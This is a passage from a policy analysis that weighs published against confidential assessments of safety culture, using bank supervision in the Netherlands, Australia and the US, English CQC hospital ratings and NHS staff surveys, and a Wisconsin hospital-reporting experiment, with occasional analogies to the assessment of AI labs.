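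DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) covers 19 banks with headquarters in the euro area, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. The authors found that boards had become better at preparing decisions and paid more systematic attention to culture than before 2015. But half of the banks had an overly positive view of their own risk culture, and at one of them the senior managers thought they were "invincible" at managing risk. At about half, the internal control functions were not sufficiently involved in decisions. Another bank's leaders gave their attention to commercial successes and ignored the business that staff had turned down as too risky, so employees concluded that sales mattered more. (It is easy to imagine an AI lab that celebrates every launch and never mentions the ones it cancelled.)

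These examples are useful to other managers, but a customer cannot use them to find out whether her own bank is the invincible one. She also cannot work out how common the faults are across banking, because DNB mostly examined banks it was already worried about. The figures are imprecise too, since half of 19 banks is not a whole number. DNB warns that it tailors its examinations to each institution and that only limited comparisons are possible.

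Anonymity also makes it easy for a bank to assume that the criticism is about another bank. DNB found that critical discussion was especially limited at banks that were too optimistic about their risk culture, and these are presumably the least likely to recognize themselves in an unnamed example. They get their own findings privately as well as the thematic report, but outsiders can't ask them about those findings.

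Supervisors' private findings occasionally leak. In 2015 a newspaper obtained a letter from DNB to the board of ABN Amro, a state-owned bank that the government was preparing to sell. NL Times' *ABN Amro out of Central Bank's control* (2015) reported that the bank had "insufficient understanding" of its board's other positions and personal interests. The letter concerned conflicts of interest and insider-trading rules and was not a culture assessment. But the taxpayers who owned the bank had an obvious interest in its contents, which they learned only because someone broke the rules by leaking it.

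### Did the private findings change anything?

In 2013 the Dutch central bank, DNB, wrote that most institutions with high-risk behaviour had acted decisively to eliminate the risks. Some changed their boards, while others revised their strategy or took coaching. In 2015 it reported that supervisory boards, which oversee the managers of Dutch firms, had become quicker to confront problems between them.

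Almost all of this evidence comes from DNB. The main exception is an evaluation by an independent Dutch consultancy, which drew on the views of board members of nine financial institutions, outside experts and interested parties such as the Ministry of Finance. According to DNB, which summarises the results without naming the firm, they found the supervision professional, respectful and effective. Their responses show that the directors did not resent the process, but a board can welcome such supervision without changing its behaviour, and the summary gives no measurements of behaviour before and after.

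The 2023 report was also DNB's own work, and DNB credits it to two of its researchers, Ingeborg Rademakers and Melanie de Waal. But it describes two banks that DNB examined repeatedly, which is better evidence than a single visit. Both banks at first reflected little on their own behavior and often rushed to solutions. Bank A later made it safer to raise problems within teams, but it still tended to act before it understood the cause, and some of its people felt that the supervisor misunderstood them. Bank B became more aware of its haste, and its leaders behaved better, but staff still had little room to discuss their frustrations.

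These accounts are believable partly because they are mixed, but they cannot show that the private findings caused the improvements. Other supervisors and the banks were also paying more attention to culture, as DNB acknowledges, and public expectations had risen.

To its credit, DNB has published some doubts about its own role. It says its detailed questions and demands may reinforce the habit of quick fixes that it criticises. It also concedes that open dialogue can conflict with giving a clear message, and can make institutions less willing to acknowledge and address a risk. Defenders of confidentiality rarely mention this drawback. A private conversation may be more candid but leave the bank thinking that nothing very serious is wrong.

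### Australia published one inquiry and summarised the rest

In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, over failures that included more than 50,000 late reports of large cash transactions. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) then appointed a three-person panel to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability, and published the panel's final report in May 2018.

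The report named Commonwealth Bank throughout. The panel found that years of financial success had made the bank complacent about risks that did not show up in the accounts and slow to deal with customers' complaints. DNB keeps very similar findings private. There was no run on the bank, although its high profits and the government's guarantee of most ordinary deposits helped.

Besides publishing its findings, APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital and accepted the bank's legally enforceable undertaking to carry out a plan to fix the problems. An independent reviewer checked progress, and the bank published the reviewer's reports. APRA removed half of the capital penalty in 2020 and the rest in 2022, once it was satisfied with the work. Anyone could therefore follow the case from the findings to the fixes, which is impossible with Bank A. But because APRA combined publication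 with a capital penalty and a legal undertaking, we cannot tell how much publication contributed.

The published report was also useful to other firms. In June 2018 APRA asked 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the panel's findings, and in May 2019 it published a summary of their responses. According to the summary, many of Commonwealth Bank's problems were not unique to it. Institutions were weak at managing non-financial risks, did not always make clear who was accountable for what, and had long known about some of their weaknesses. Like DNB's thematic reports, the summary did not attribute these faults to particular firms.

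APRA let each institution decide whether to publish its self-assessment, and National Australia Bank published its own in November 2018. In July 2019 APRA publicly announced that National Australia Bank, ANZ and Westpac would each have to hold an extra A$500 million of capital because of what their self-assessments had revealed. National Australia Bank was penalised despite being candid about its faults, which might make firms less candid in future self-assessments.

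However, the regulator imposed the penalty, and it would have read the document whether or not the bank published it. If the episode did discourage frankness, it was more likely because APRA used a diagnosis to set a penalty than because the bank published the document. A royal commission was also exposing misconduct across Australian finance at the time, which gave the banks a strong reason to look contrite and makes it hard to attribute any later change to the self-assessments.

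### What supervisors had told Silicon Valley Bank

American bank examiners also keep their findings confidential, and banks are not allowed to publish them. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, released a review of the failure, along with supervisory letters that would normally have stayed secret.

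The supervisors' private warnings were quite good. In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about how it managed liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals). In May 2022 they criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit, which are largely matters of governance and culture. That summer they lowered the bank's management rating. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

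Supervisors were slow to act on these warnings. They had known about the liquidity weaknesses for 16 months when depositors fled. They had begun work on an informal enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. They had also rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly observing weak risk management. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. He partly blamed a change in the Federal Reserve's supervisory culture, which had made its staff less assertive.

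If the findings had been published in 2022, shareholders might have demanded a new risk plan while there was still time, and the Federal Reserve would have had to explain its delays. But publication might also have started the run earlier. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, which gave the customers who held them good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. In March 2023 they tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Some of the bad news was already public, because the bank's accounts showed its losses on bonds, but most outsiders did little about it until the bank announced that it needed new capital.

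The case therefore does little to show that publication would have saved the bank, but it is strong evidence that private findings can go unenforced even when the assessor has the power to punish. The public could also judge the supervisors' work only after it had failed, which is troubling.

### Which reasons for secrecy apply outside banking

The most distinctive argument for secrecy in banking is that publishing a critical finding could cause a run. A bank lends out money that its depositors can demand back at once, so each of them has a reason to withdraw their money before the others do. Even a sound bank can fail if enough people believe that it will. A critical report cannot make a nuclear reactor melt down, and an AI lab's customers cannot withdraw its assets overnight. Customers can cancel contracts and investors can refuse further funding, which could hurt a lab badly. But this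 usually takes longer than a bank run, and a lab with a good answer to a finding would have time to give it.

Supervisors also want to intervene early. DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* explains that DNB looks for risky behaviour so that it can press for changes before the risks materialise. If DNB published a judgement about something that has not yet gone wrong, the bank might become as defensive as INPO expected utilities to be, and DNB might soften its next finding. The same argument applies to any industry in which assessors try to prevent accidents, including AI. It is much weaker once an organisation has accepted a finding and missed the deadline for dealing with it.

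The argument from trust also applies to AI labs, but less fully than supervisors tend to suggest. Colleagues can guess who talked on a board of six or a small testing team, but not in a survey of thousands of staff. DNB developed its strictest secrecy for its work with boards, where it is hardest to protect the source without also protecting the institution.

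## What has publishing ratings and staff surveys done in English health care?

English health care does nearly the opposite of what INPO and DNB do. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals, general practitioners (GPs) and care homes in England, publishes a grade for most of the places it inspects. The National Health Service (NHS) also surveys its staff every year and publishes the results for each named employer, including what staff expect to happen if they report a problem. England is therefore a good place to look for evidence that publication brings large benefits or badly damages candour.

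### How an inspection becomes a grade

The CQC's current scheme followed a public inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). In September 2013 the CQC began sending large teams of inspectors, clinicians and people with experience of using care into every hospital. The teams asked whether each main service was safe, effective, caring, responsive to people's needs and well led, and graded it outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. According to *Wisdom of patients*, a study of patient feedback, the CQC then combined these grades into one for the hospital and another for the trust, using rules it had not published.

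The ratings cover culture mainly under the "well led" question, which asks whether leaders encourage learning and promote an open and fair culture, but also covers governance and management in general. Culture is therefore only part of one of the five questions, so someone who reads only the overall grade learns very little about it.

In November 2023 the CQC began introducing a single assessment framework for every kind of provider. It kept the five questions and the four grades but divided the questions into 34 "quality statements", one of which is about freedom to speak up. Inspectors score the statements they choose to examine, and the scores are added up into grades. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) covers the first 980 assessments. On average they used about nine of the 34 statements,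 so two services with the same grade may have been examined quite differently. Only 63 percent covered whether the service was well led, and of those that covered safety, 43 percent included "learning culture".

CQC now wants to replace this framework. Its *Our initial response to our public consultation* (2026) proposes separate frameworks for four sectors and an end to scoring. Inspectors would judge each of the five questions directly, using written descriptions of each grade. Each trust would keep a single grade for how well led it is. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks the draft for hospitals gives more attention to governance and culture. CQC had planned to publish final versions in summer 2026, but its 27 August update, *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*, describes all of them as drafts still in testing. The 2023 framework therefore remained in use that autumn.

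After an inspection, the CQC publishes its report on its website, usually with a grade. According to the CQC's *How we publish our findings*, the provider then has to write an action plan, and a hospital trust also discusses the findings with other local health bodies at a "quality summit". Since 2015 the law has also required providers such as care homes to display their grades on their websites and where visitors will see them on their premises, even if the grade is "inadequate".

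### What the Manchester and King's Fund evaluation found

Between 2015 and 2018, Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, a health charity, carried out the first major evaluation of the scheme, with government funding. The researchers studied hospitals, mental health care, GPs and social care in six parts of England. They interviewed 170 people, including staff, inspectors and patient groups, and analysed national performance data. The King's Fund's *Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance* lists eight ways a regulator can affect a provider. The right-hand column below is this report's inference from those descriptions.

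| Type of effect | What happens | Does the public need to see findings on a named provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | The provider improves things before inspectors arrive | No, though a public grade raises the stakes |
| Directive | The regulator orders a change or closes the service | No |
| Organisational | An inspection prompts managers to rethink leadership or culture | No |
| Relational | Inspectors influence managers in informal conversations | No |
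| Informational | Patients, relatives or funders use the findings to make choices | Yes, for patients and relatives |
| Stakeholder | Other health bodies step in to help or apply pressure | No, if those bodies can see the findings |
| Lateral | Providers learn from each other | No, if peers can see the findings |
| Systemic | Combined findings reveal problems across a sector | No, a thematic report would do |

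The researchers found examples of all eight. But only the informational effect clearly depends on publication, and the evidence for it was weak. After a maternity service was rated inadequate, about as many women used it as before, but the relatives of some care home residents looked up the home's report before choosing it. Publication may well work better for care homes, where families often have several to choose from and some time to compare them.

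Publication could still work, because managers may dread a bad grade even if patients ignore it. Trials of public and private reports have tested this idea more directly. The interviews contained plenty of evidence that providers prepared for inspections. Some made quality a higher priority as a result, while others put a lot of effort into getting through the inspection instead of improving care.

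The King's Fund was especially struck by how much the regulator's effect depended on the relationship between its staff and the people they inspected. DNB makes a similar point about trust, and uses it to justify secrecy. Yet one mental health provider met the CQC regularly and told it about its challenges, knowing that the CQC publishes its reports. An organisation can therefore have a frank working relationship with an assessor that publishes, though one example can't show that publication has no effect on candour.

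Inspection and rating had small and mixed effects on the indicators for emergency departments, maternity services and GP prescribing. The researchers suggest that routine data may be too crude to pick up the changes people described in interviews. This is possible, but people who have just been through a demanding inspection may also overestimate how much it changed.

### Emergency departments before and after inspection

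*Measurement and improvement of emergency department performance through inspection and rating* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) looked at emergency departments in more detail. They suit this kind of study because the CQC inspects and grades them separately and the NHS collects a lot of data on them. The study linked the grades from first inspections between 2013 and 2016 to records of patient visits at 118 trusts.

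They used six indicators. Three were median times: from arrival to a first assessment, from arrival to treatment, and from arrival to departure. The others were the share of patients who left before treatment, the share who came back unplanned within a week, and the share who spent less than four hours in the department. (The NHS's target for the last of these was 95 percent.)

The researchers first asked whether departments that later got good grades were already performing better before the inspections began. The detailed results show a relationship on one of the six indicators, although the paper's abstract reports none. The share of patients who left within four hours was 1.6 percentage points higher in departments later rated good or outstanding. If the indicators were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in four, so this is not strong evidence that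 the grades reflect performance.

They then compared each department's performance before and after its inspection, allowing for seasonal and national changes. None of the six indicators changed significantly, whether the grade was good or bad. The estimate for the time to first assessment was too uncertain to show much, but some of the others were fairly precise. In the six months after a bad grade, the share of patients seen within four hours, the service's best-known target, fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.1. It is therefore unlikely that bad grades led to a worthwhile improvement on that target.

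Allen and colleagues found the same result when they counted from the day the CQC published its report instead of the day of the inspection. This is the closest their study comes to testing the effect of publication, but it is a weak test because every department in the study got a public grade and the NHS was already publishing all six indicators every month. A hospital whose waiting times are already public may have little more to fear from a published inspection. AI labs publish nothing comparable about how their staff handle safety concerns, so a published finding could tell outsiders much more.

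The study also provides little evidence about the lowest rating, because only seven trusts were rated inadequate and the researchers had to combine them with the many rated as requiring improvement. None of the six indicators measures culture, and a department could become much more willing to report mistakes without patients moving through it any faster.

### Castro's study of acute hospitals

In her doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Evaluating the effect of external inspections of the Care Quality Commission*, Castro (2018) used a wider set of measures for acute hospitals: falls that harmed patients, pressure ulcers, mortality, waits in emergency departments, waits for planned treatment, whether patients felt they were treated with dignity, and how many staff left. For each measure, she looked for a sudden jump or a change in the trend when the CQC announced an inspection and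 again when the inspectors came.

The visits were not associated with improvements. Some changes were statistically significant but too small to matter much to patients. Announcing the visits had more effect, as waiting times dropped and, for a while, fewer staff left. Castro interprets this as a quick response to the pressure of an approaching visit.

*The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) reports part of this work and covers all 155 acute trusts in England from April 2012 to June 2016. According to the University of York's *Questions over external NHS inspections*, rates of harmful falls and pressure ulcers were already improving before the inspections, and improved more slowly afterwards. This does not show that the inspections did harm. According to the thesis, the hospitals that had been improving fastest had started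 from the worst position and later moved towards the average, which tends to happen with or without an inspection.

Both research teams measured what happened around a particular inspection. If hospitals behave better all the time because the CQC might come and might publish what it sees, there would be no jump on the day of the inspection, and these methods would miss the effect. Castro makes this point herself and mentions the scandals that happened when oversight was lighter. The studies are therefore good evidence that one more inspection with a public grade does little for a hospital that already expects inspections, but much weaker evidence about introducing published assessments in an industry that has never had them.

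### Preparing for the inspectors

Castro also asked three trusts what an inspection had cost them. The lowest total was about £170,000 to £256,000, at a small trust in the south, and the highest was about £351,000 to £418,000, at a large London teaching trust. These figures include the annual fees that trusts pay to the CQC whether or not inspectors visit. The totals were no more than about 0.16 percent of a hospital's annual income.

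On the lowest estimate, preparation that the London trust chose to do cost about £204,000, and responding after the inspection cost about £4,000. The largest single item was £125,000 for improvements to the premises, such as deep cleaning and painting, which the trust said it would not otherwise have made. Painting does much more to impress inspectors than to protect patients. However, the managers' estimates rely on memory, and some of the preparation, such as reviewing clinical standards, was probably worth doing anyway.

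A private inspection would encourage some of this too. Staff at the plants INPO inspects presumably tidy up before its teams arrive. So Castro's figures measure the adverse effects of an inspection with consequences, and they don't isolate the part caused by publication.

NHS Alliance's *CQC inspections are still not fit for purpose* (2026) reports a survey of trust leaders in which 13 percent agreed that the benefits of their latest inspection justified its cost and 50 percent disagreed. Leaders complained of factual errors and of inspectors without the right expertise. The NHS Alliance represents the organisations that the CQC grades, so some hostility is to be expected. Still, more leaders agreed (38 percent) than disagreed (31 percent) that the CQC supported improvements in care.

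### Defensiveness and staff who leave

A good reputation can also make managers defensive. The CQC rated West Suffolk, a hospital trust in the east of England, "outstanding" in January 2018. Later that year the widower of a patient received an anonymous letter raising concerns about her treatment. The trust asked staff for fingerprints and handwriting samples to find out who had written it. In January 2020 the CQC cut the trust's rating by two grades, to "requires improvement", and criticised its leadership.

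The published grade was not necessarily to blame. A trust with a top rating has more to lose from bad news, but managers hunted for whistleblowers long before anyone published ratings, and a trust with no rating might have done the same. The episode does show that an outstanding grade does not reliably mean staff can safely speak up. By downgrading the trust publicly, the CQC also let staff and everyone else know that the trust's behaviour was unacceptable, which it could not have done with a confidential letter to the board.

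An "inadequate" rating may also put off the nurses and doctors a hospital needs to recruit in order to improve. The closest evidence in Castro's thesis concerns staff who leave. In trusts with low ratings in 2009, neither the announcement nor the inspection changed how many left, while trusts rated good lost more staff after inspections. This doesn't fit the idea that a bad grade drives people away. However, she grouped the trusts by grades that were several years old, so her results are weak evidence about the effect of a new bad grade, and they don't cover people who never applied. The problem would probably be worse for an AI lab, because a good researcher can move to a rival more easily than a nurse can move to another town.

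### Old grades

A published rating stays on the website and on the wall until the CQC replaces it. The CQC inspected 15,757 locations in 2019, but it suspended routine inspections when the pandemic began and inspected only 6,381 in 2020. The number had hardly recovered by 2023. According to DHSC, the average age of a rating rose from two years in 2020 to three years and 11 months in July 2024. Those figures cover ratings from the older framework, which made up more than 99 percent of all ratings since 2014.

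| Grades still in force in July 2024 | Average age |
|---|---|
| All locations | 3 years 11 months |
| Outstanding | 4 years 11 months |
| Inadequate | 1 year |
| GP practices | 5 years 6 months |
| NHS acute hospitals | 2 years 9 months |

The best grades are the oldest because the CQC gives priority to places it is worried about. This is a sensible way to use inspectors, but it makes the grades less useful to the public. A patient who picks an outstanding service is relying on an inspection that is, on average, almost five years old, and the managers who earned the grade may have left. Services rated as requiring improvement waited nearly a year on average for another inspection, so some will have kept a bad grade long after they fixed the problem.

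The date on a grade can also be misleading. If inspectors look at only two of the five questions, the CQC carries forward its old answers to the other three and puts a new date on the overall grade. Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester had an overall grade dated 2023 that relied on three answers from 2019. DHSC could not work out how common this is.

The single assessment framework was supposed to solve the problem by letting CQC collect evidence continuously and update ratings at any time. Instead, around 500 assessment reports were waiting to be processed at the start of 2025, though CQC had reduced the number to four by that December (CQC, 2025). CQC has since sped up, carrying out more than 9,600 assessments by August 2026 against a target of 9,000. But some trusts in the NHS Alliance's survey were still waiting more than a year for their reports.

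Confidential grades also go out of date, but INPO's audience knows the plants and can give less weight to an old grade, whereas a patient in a waiting room has only the rating on the poster. Outdated ratings would matter a great deal for AI labs, since a lab can replace its models, its leadership and half its staff in much less than four years. An assessor that published a lab's rating would need either to repeat the assessment often or to withdraw the rating after a set period, perhaps a year.

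### Why English schools lost their single-word grades

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used the same four words as the CQC for its overall grades until September 2024, when the government abolished those grades for state schools. The government said a one-word grade gave parents very little information about a school but had high stakes for staff.

The death of Ruth Perry, head teacher of Caversham Primary School in Reading, had made the subject urgent. In November 2022 inspectors rated her school good in every category except leadership and management, which they rated inadequate because of problems with safeguarding, the rules that protect children from harm. That made the school's overall rating inadequate. Perry killed herself in January 2023, before the report came out, and a coroner later ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. Inspectors returned in the summer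 of 2023 and rated the school good.

There is an argument for letting one serious fault decide the grade. A school that doesn't protect its pupils can't make up for that with good teaching, and an AI lab that punishes people for reporting dangers would be in a similar position. But parents could not tell from the word "inadequate" that the teaching was good, or that the school might fix its faults within months. The grade also fell very heavily on one identifiable person. Any published finding about the leadership of a small organisation is likely to do this, even if the assessor avoids naming anybody.

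Ofsted decided that its summary rating was doing harm, but it went on publishing its inspection reports and its grades for separate areas such as behaviour and leadership. In November 2025 it moved to report cards that grade more areas on a five-point scale.

The CQC has kept its single-word ratings. NHS Providers, which represented trusts, listed five purposes that people had proposed for them: accountability, choice, better performance, spotting failures and reassuring the public. One word seems unlikely to serve all five well, because a rating strict enough to give early warning of failures will sometimes alarm people unnecessarily, and one designed to reassure them will miss some failures.

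### What the NHS publishes about speaking up

The NHS Staff Survey is closer to an assessment of safety culture than any of these grades. It has run every year since 2003. NHS England, the national body that oversees the health service, commissions it, and the Picker Institute, a research charity, coordinates it. Trusts must take part, but their employees can decline. About 775,000 people answered the 2024 survey, roughly half of those invited.

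Some of the survey questions are almost exactly what an assessor would want to ask at an AI lab. Staff rate how far they agree that they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, and that they feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them. They are also asked whether they are confident that their organisation would address the concern. This is useful because people can stop reporting problems when they think nothing will be done, as well as when they are afraid.

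In 2024 about 62 percent of surveyed staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would act if they did. The first figure had been in the low sixties every year since 2021, so publishing it has evidently not been enough to raise it.

The NHS publishes each trust's results by name, next to the average for similar organisations. Staff reply to an outside contractor, and their employer does not see individual questionnaires. The organisers also withhold results for any group with fewer than ten respondents. The NHS thus publishes its findings while keeping its sources confidential, a combination that defenders of secrecy sometimes treat as impractical. This is easier with questionnaires than with interviews, because ticked boxes don't reveal a person's way of speaking.

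Veronica Toffolutti and David Stuckler, in *A Culture of Openness Is Associated With Lower Mortality Rates Among 137 English National Health Service Acute Trusts* (2019), used staff survey data to score each trust for openness. A one-point increase in the standardised score was associated with a 6.5 percent lower death rate. That would be a very large effect if openness caused it. But well-run hospitals probably have both fewer deaths and more open staff, and people may find it easier to be open where less goes wrong. The study gives good reason to treat staff survey answers as a sign of how a hospital is doing, but weaker reason to expect that raising the score would save lives.

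Publishing scores for named organisations gives managers a motive to raise them without making real improvements. Managers can't see how each person answered, but they can remind staff that a bad result will be in the local paper, or chase replies from the departments they expect to be happy.

This is probably either not widespread or not working, because the published results are unflattering. After two decades of surveys, nearly four in ten respondents still do not say they feel safe to speak up, and the results are published with their employers' names. The true share may be higher, particularly if the most frightened staff are among the half who don't reply. But hundreds of thousands of NHS staff are evidently willing to give unflattering answers that they know will be published, as long as nobody can trace the answers to them.

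## Does publication bring more improvement, and does it cost candour?

Every English hospital gets a public grade from the CQC, so research on English hospitals can't show whether private grades would have worked as well. An experiment in Wisconsin comes much closer to a direct comparison. In 2001 an employers' group there published some hospitals' results, gave others theirs in confidence, and gave the rest no results.

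There is less evidence on candour, and it is less direct. The most careful study is of a committee of central bankers who learned that almost everything they said would eventually be made public.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

The employers' group was the Alliance, a cooperative that buys health care around Madison. Its report, QualityCounts, rated 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin by comparing their deaths and complications with the numbers expected. It gave separate ratings for surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity care. The Alliance ranked the hospitals, highlighted the best ones in colour and put the report in the Madison newspaper. Some employers also sent it to their workers' homes.

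Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around this report. They randomly divided Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals into a group that received private reports on their own performance and a group that received nothing. The 24 hospitals in the public report were those in the Alliance's area, so they were not randomly assigned. The researchers dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data and gave a total of 115, but the groups in their table (24 public, 41 private and 46 with no report) add up to 111.

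The three groups did not differ significantly in size or performance at the start, but only 5 percent of the public-report hospitals began with the top maternity rating, compared with 21 and 26 percent in the other groups, so they had more room to improve. These hospitals had also dealt with the Alliance before, which may have made them more willing to respond to it.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
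|---|---|---|---|
| How hospitals entered the group | By location | At random | At random |
| Maternity improvement activities after nine months, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heart care improvement activities after nine months, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

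The figures on bleeding are the most striking. Hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their maternity scores as hospitals whose scores appeared in the newspaper, but they were much less likely to act on them. However, the hospitals reported their own actions, and those that had just had bad publicity had a reason to say they were fixing things.

The extra effort went only into the areas the report covered. When the researchers asked where hospitals had focused most of their improvement work overall, all three groups gave similar answers, such as pain control and preventing falls.

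*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then checked whether care had improved after two years. It concentrated on maternity care, where the original scores had varied most. About a third of the public-report hospitals had improved significantly and 5 percent had declined. In the private-report group, about a quarter had improved and 14 percent had declined. The gap was much wider among hospitals that began with poor scores (last row of the table). Of these, the hospitals given a private report seem to have done no better than those given no report.

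A second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, was less favourable to publication. Hospitals with public reports and those with private ones both improved more than hospitals with no report, but there was no detectable difference between public and private. Most of the discrepancy between the two analyses came from one large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell. When the researchers excluded it, the public group again improved more than the private group. But the public group had only 20 maternity units, so excluding the one that got worse could easily exaggerate the benefit of publication.

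*Public reporting of health system performance* (Chen 2010), an evidence review written for an Australian health agency, lists the Wisconsin study among those that found similar improvement under public and private reporting. It lists the same result for heart bypass surgery in Ontario. The Wisconsin experiment is therefore decent evidence that publication prompts more activity from poor performers, and weaker evidence that it improves the average hospital more than a private report would.

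The private reports in Wisconsin were also a weak form of confidential assessment. They gave hospitals less information about their peers than the public-report hospitals got, and nobody followed them up, so managers could ignore them. Under INPO's private system, by contrast, INPO's president reads out a plant's grade to the heads of the other utilities, and the plant's insurer sees it too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether publication would bring more improvement than a private system as demanding as INPO's.

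### Embarrassment without lost customers

Hibbard and colleagues found no shift away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones after a public report on hospitals in Wisconsin, although the usual theory is that publication works because customers go elsewhere. They examined 2,234 hospital stays among people insured through the Alliance's members, in the year before and the year after the report. Only 4 percent of people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the first couple of months.

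The report did change what people thought. Before it came out, 40 percent of those surveyed could correctly name a lower-rated hospital. Immediately afterwards, 63 percent of people who had come across the report could. Two years later the figure was 46 percent, and only 14 percent of a new random sample had encountered the report in any way. Hibbard and colleagues emphasise that the effect on reputation lasted for two years, but most of it had evidently faded by then.

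Hospital managers had predicted roughly this. In the earlier survey, those with poor scores in the public report expected it to harm their image, but managers' expectations about market share did not vary with their scores. The researchers conclude that concern for reputation was more likely than concern for market share to have motivated improvement. Reputation can affect donations and the recruitment of doctors and nurses, and some managers presumably also dislike seeing their hospital at the bottom of a list in the local paper.

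Switching hospitals may have been unusually hard in Wisconsin. More than 85 percent of doctors in the area belonged to groups that practised only at one hospital or its partners, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. Where switching is easier, publication might prompt improvement through lost customers as well as embarrassment.

The managers also expected to be publicly scored again. When the researchers asked the public-report hospitals how they would score in the next public report, two years later, three-quarters of the low-scoring ones expected to improve. The Alliance had not issued another report by the time the 2005 paper appeared. Hibbard and colleagues nevertheless list expecting another report as one of the conditions for success, along with wide distribution and a layout that makes the best and worst performers obvious. What happened to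 Ofsted's one-word grades suggests a problem with the layout condition, because a format simple enough to frighten managers into action is also likely to be crude.

### Why studies of public reporting disagree

Reviews that pool the research come to different conclusions about whether publishing performance data brings improvement. David Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed the evidence from health care in 2018 for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. Their summary, *Can the public release of performance data in health care influence the behaviour...*, covers 12 studies, four of them randomised trials. The studies suggest that publication makes little or no difference to where patients go, what doctors and hospitals decide to do, or how well providers perform overall, though five suggest that some patients may do slightly better. Metcalfe and colleagues have low certainty in all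 these results and consider the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly.

It is odd that patients might do better if providers perform no better. But the result on overall performance comes from one study of 82 providers, so it is probably best to treat the effect on performance as unknown.

Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) are more positive in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*. Most of the 45 studies they found reported that publication had good effects on improvement work, patients' choices or clinical results. They called the evidence "moderate" if more than half of the studies on a question had significant positive results. This method ignores the size of effects, and it makes the evidence look stronger when journals prefer to publish positive results over null ones. Their conclusion differs from Cochrane's mainly because they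 accepted weaker designs, including studies with no comparison group.

How much improvement publication seems to bring depends on the comparison. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery at the end of the 1980s. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a recent review, reports that the rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992, at good and bad hospitals alike. But heart surgery was also getting safer elsewhere at the time, and one of the New York studies that Chen lists found that publication had no effect on deaths.

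Germany has required hospitals to report on their quality since 2004, without tying payment to the results. Esra Eren Bayindir and Jonas Schreyögg of the University of Hamburg studied the results for 2012 to 2019, as summarised in Medical Xpress' *Public reporting has not improved German hospital quality, finds study* (2023). They found that hospitals with low ratings tended to move up a category, while those with high ratings tended to move down. Some indicators did not improve at all.

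The researchers conclude that motivation and market forces were not enough to keep the best hospitals at the top. Another possible explanation is that extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average, as they did in Castro's study of English hospitals. Every German hospital reported, so there is no unpublished group to show how much scores would have moved without publication. A study of only the worst hospitals would have made publication look successful. Drift towards the average doesn't account for the Wisconsin result for poor performers, because the hospitals with private reports or none also started at the bottom, and most of them stayed there.

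Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in effect, not just in method, because "publication" covers very different things. In Korea, according to a study that Prang and colleagues summarise, the first release of caesarean rates reduced them slightly and later releases had no effect. That fits the suspicion that the English studies were too late to capture the effect of publication when it was new, because they looked at hospitals long used to inspection. After the Lazio region of Italy began publishing, its hospitals became about a third more likely to operate on hip fractures within 48 hours, which a manager can bring about by rearranging the operating schedule.

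Relations between the publisher and the organisations it assesses also matter. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) compared 11 American communities where employers had produced hospital report cards, as the Alliance did. Some report cards led to improvements, but others had less impact because employers and hospitals disagreed about how to measure quality and whether to publish at all. Wisconsin's report card may have been one of the more effective ones. Many published reports also reach very few people. *Digital Public Reporting Systems for Evaluating Health Care Quality* (Du, Suomi and Damalie, 2026) suggests that people still make little use of them because the information does not match what they need.

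Publication can also do harm. Cochrane's *Impact of public release of performance data* quotes Metcalfe's warning that it could encourage providers to game the system or to avoid patients who are likely to do badly. None of the studies in Metcalfe's review measured these effects, so they don't show whether the effects occur. Chen found some evidence that doctors avoid risk when reports name individual doctors, and less sign of harm when reports name hospitals. An assessor at an AI lab would have a similar reason to publish findings about the lab instead of about each research team. A team lead with a public score might try to avoid testing the models most likely to misbehave, even though those models need to be tested.

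### Central bankers who learned they had an audience

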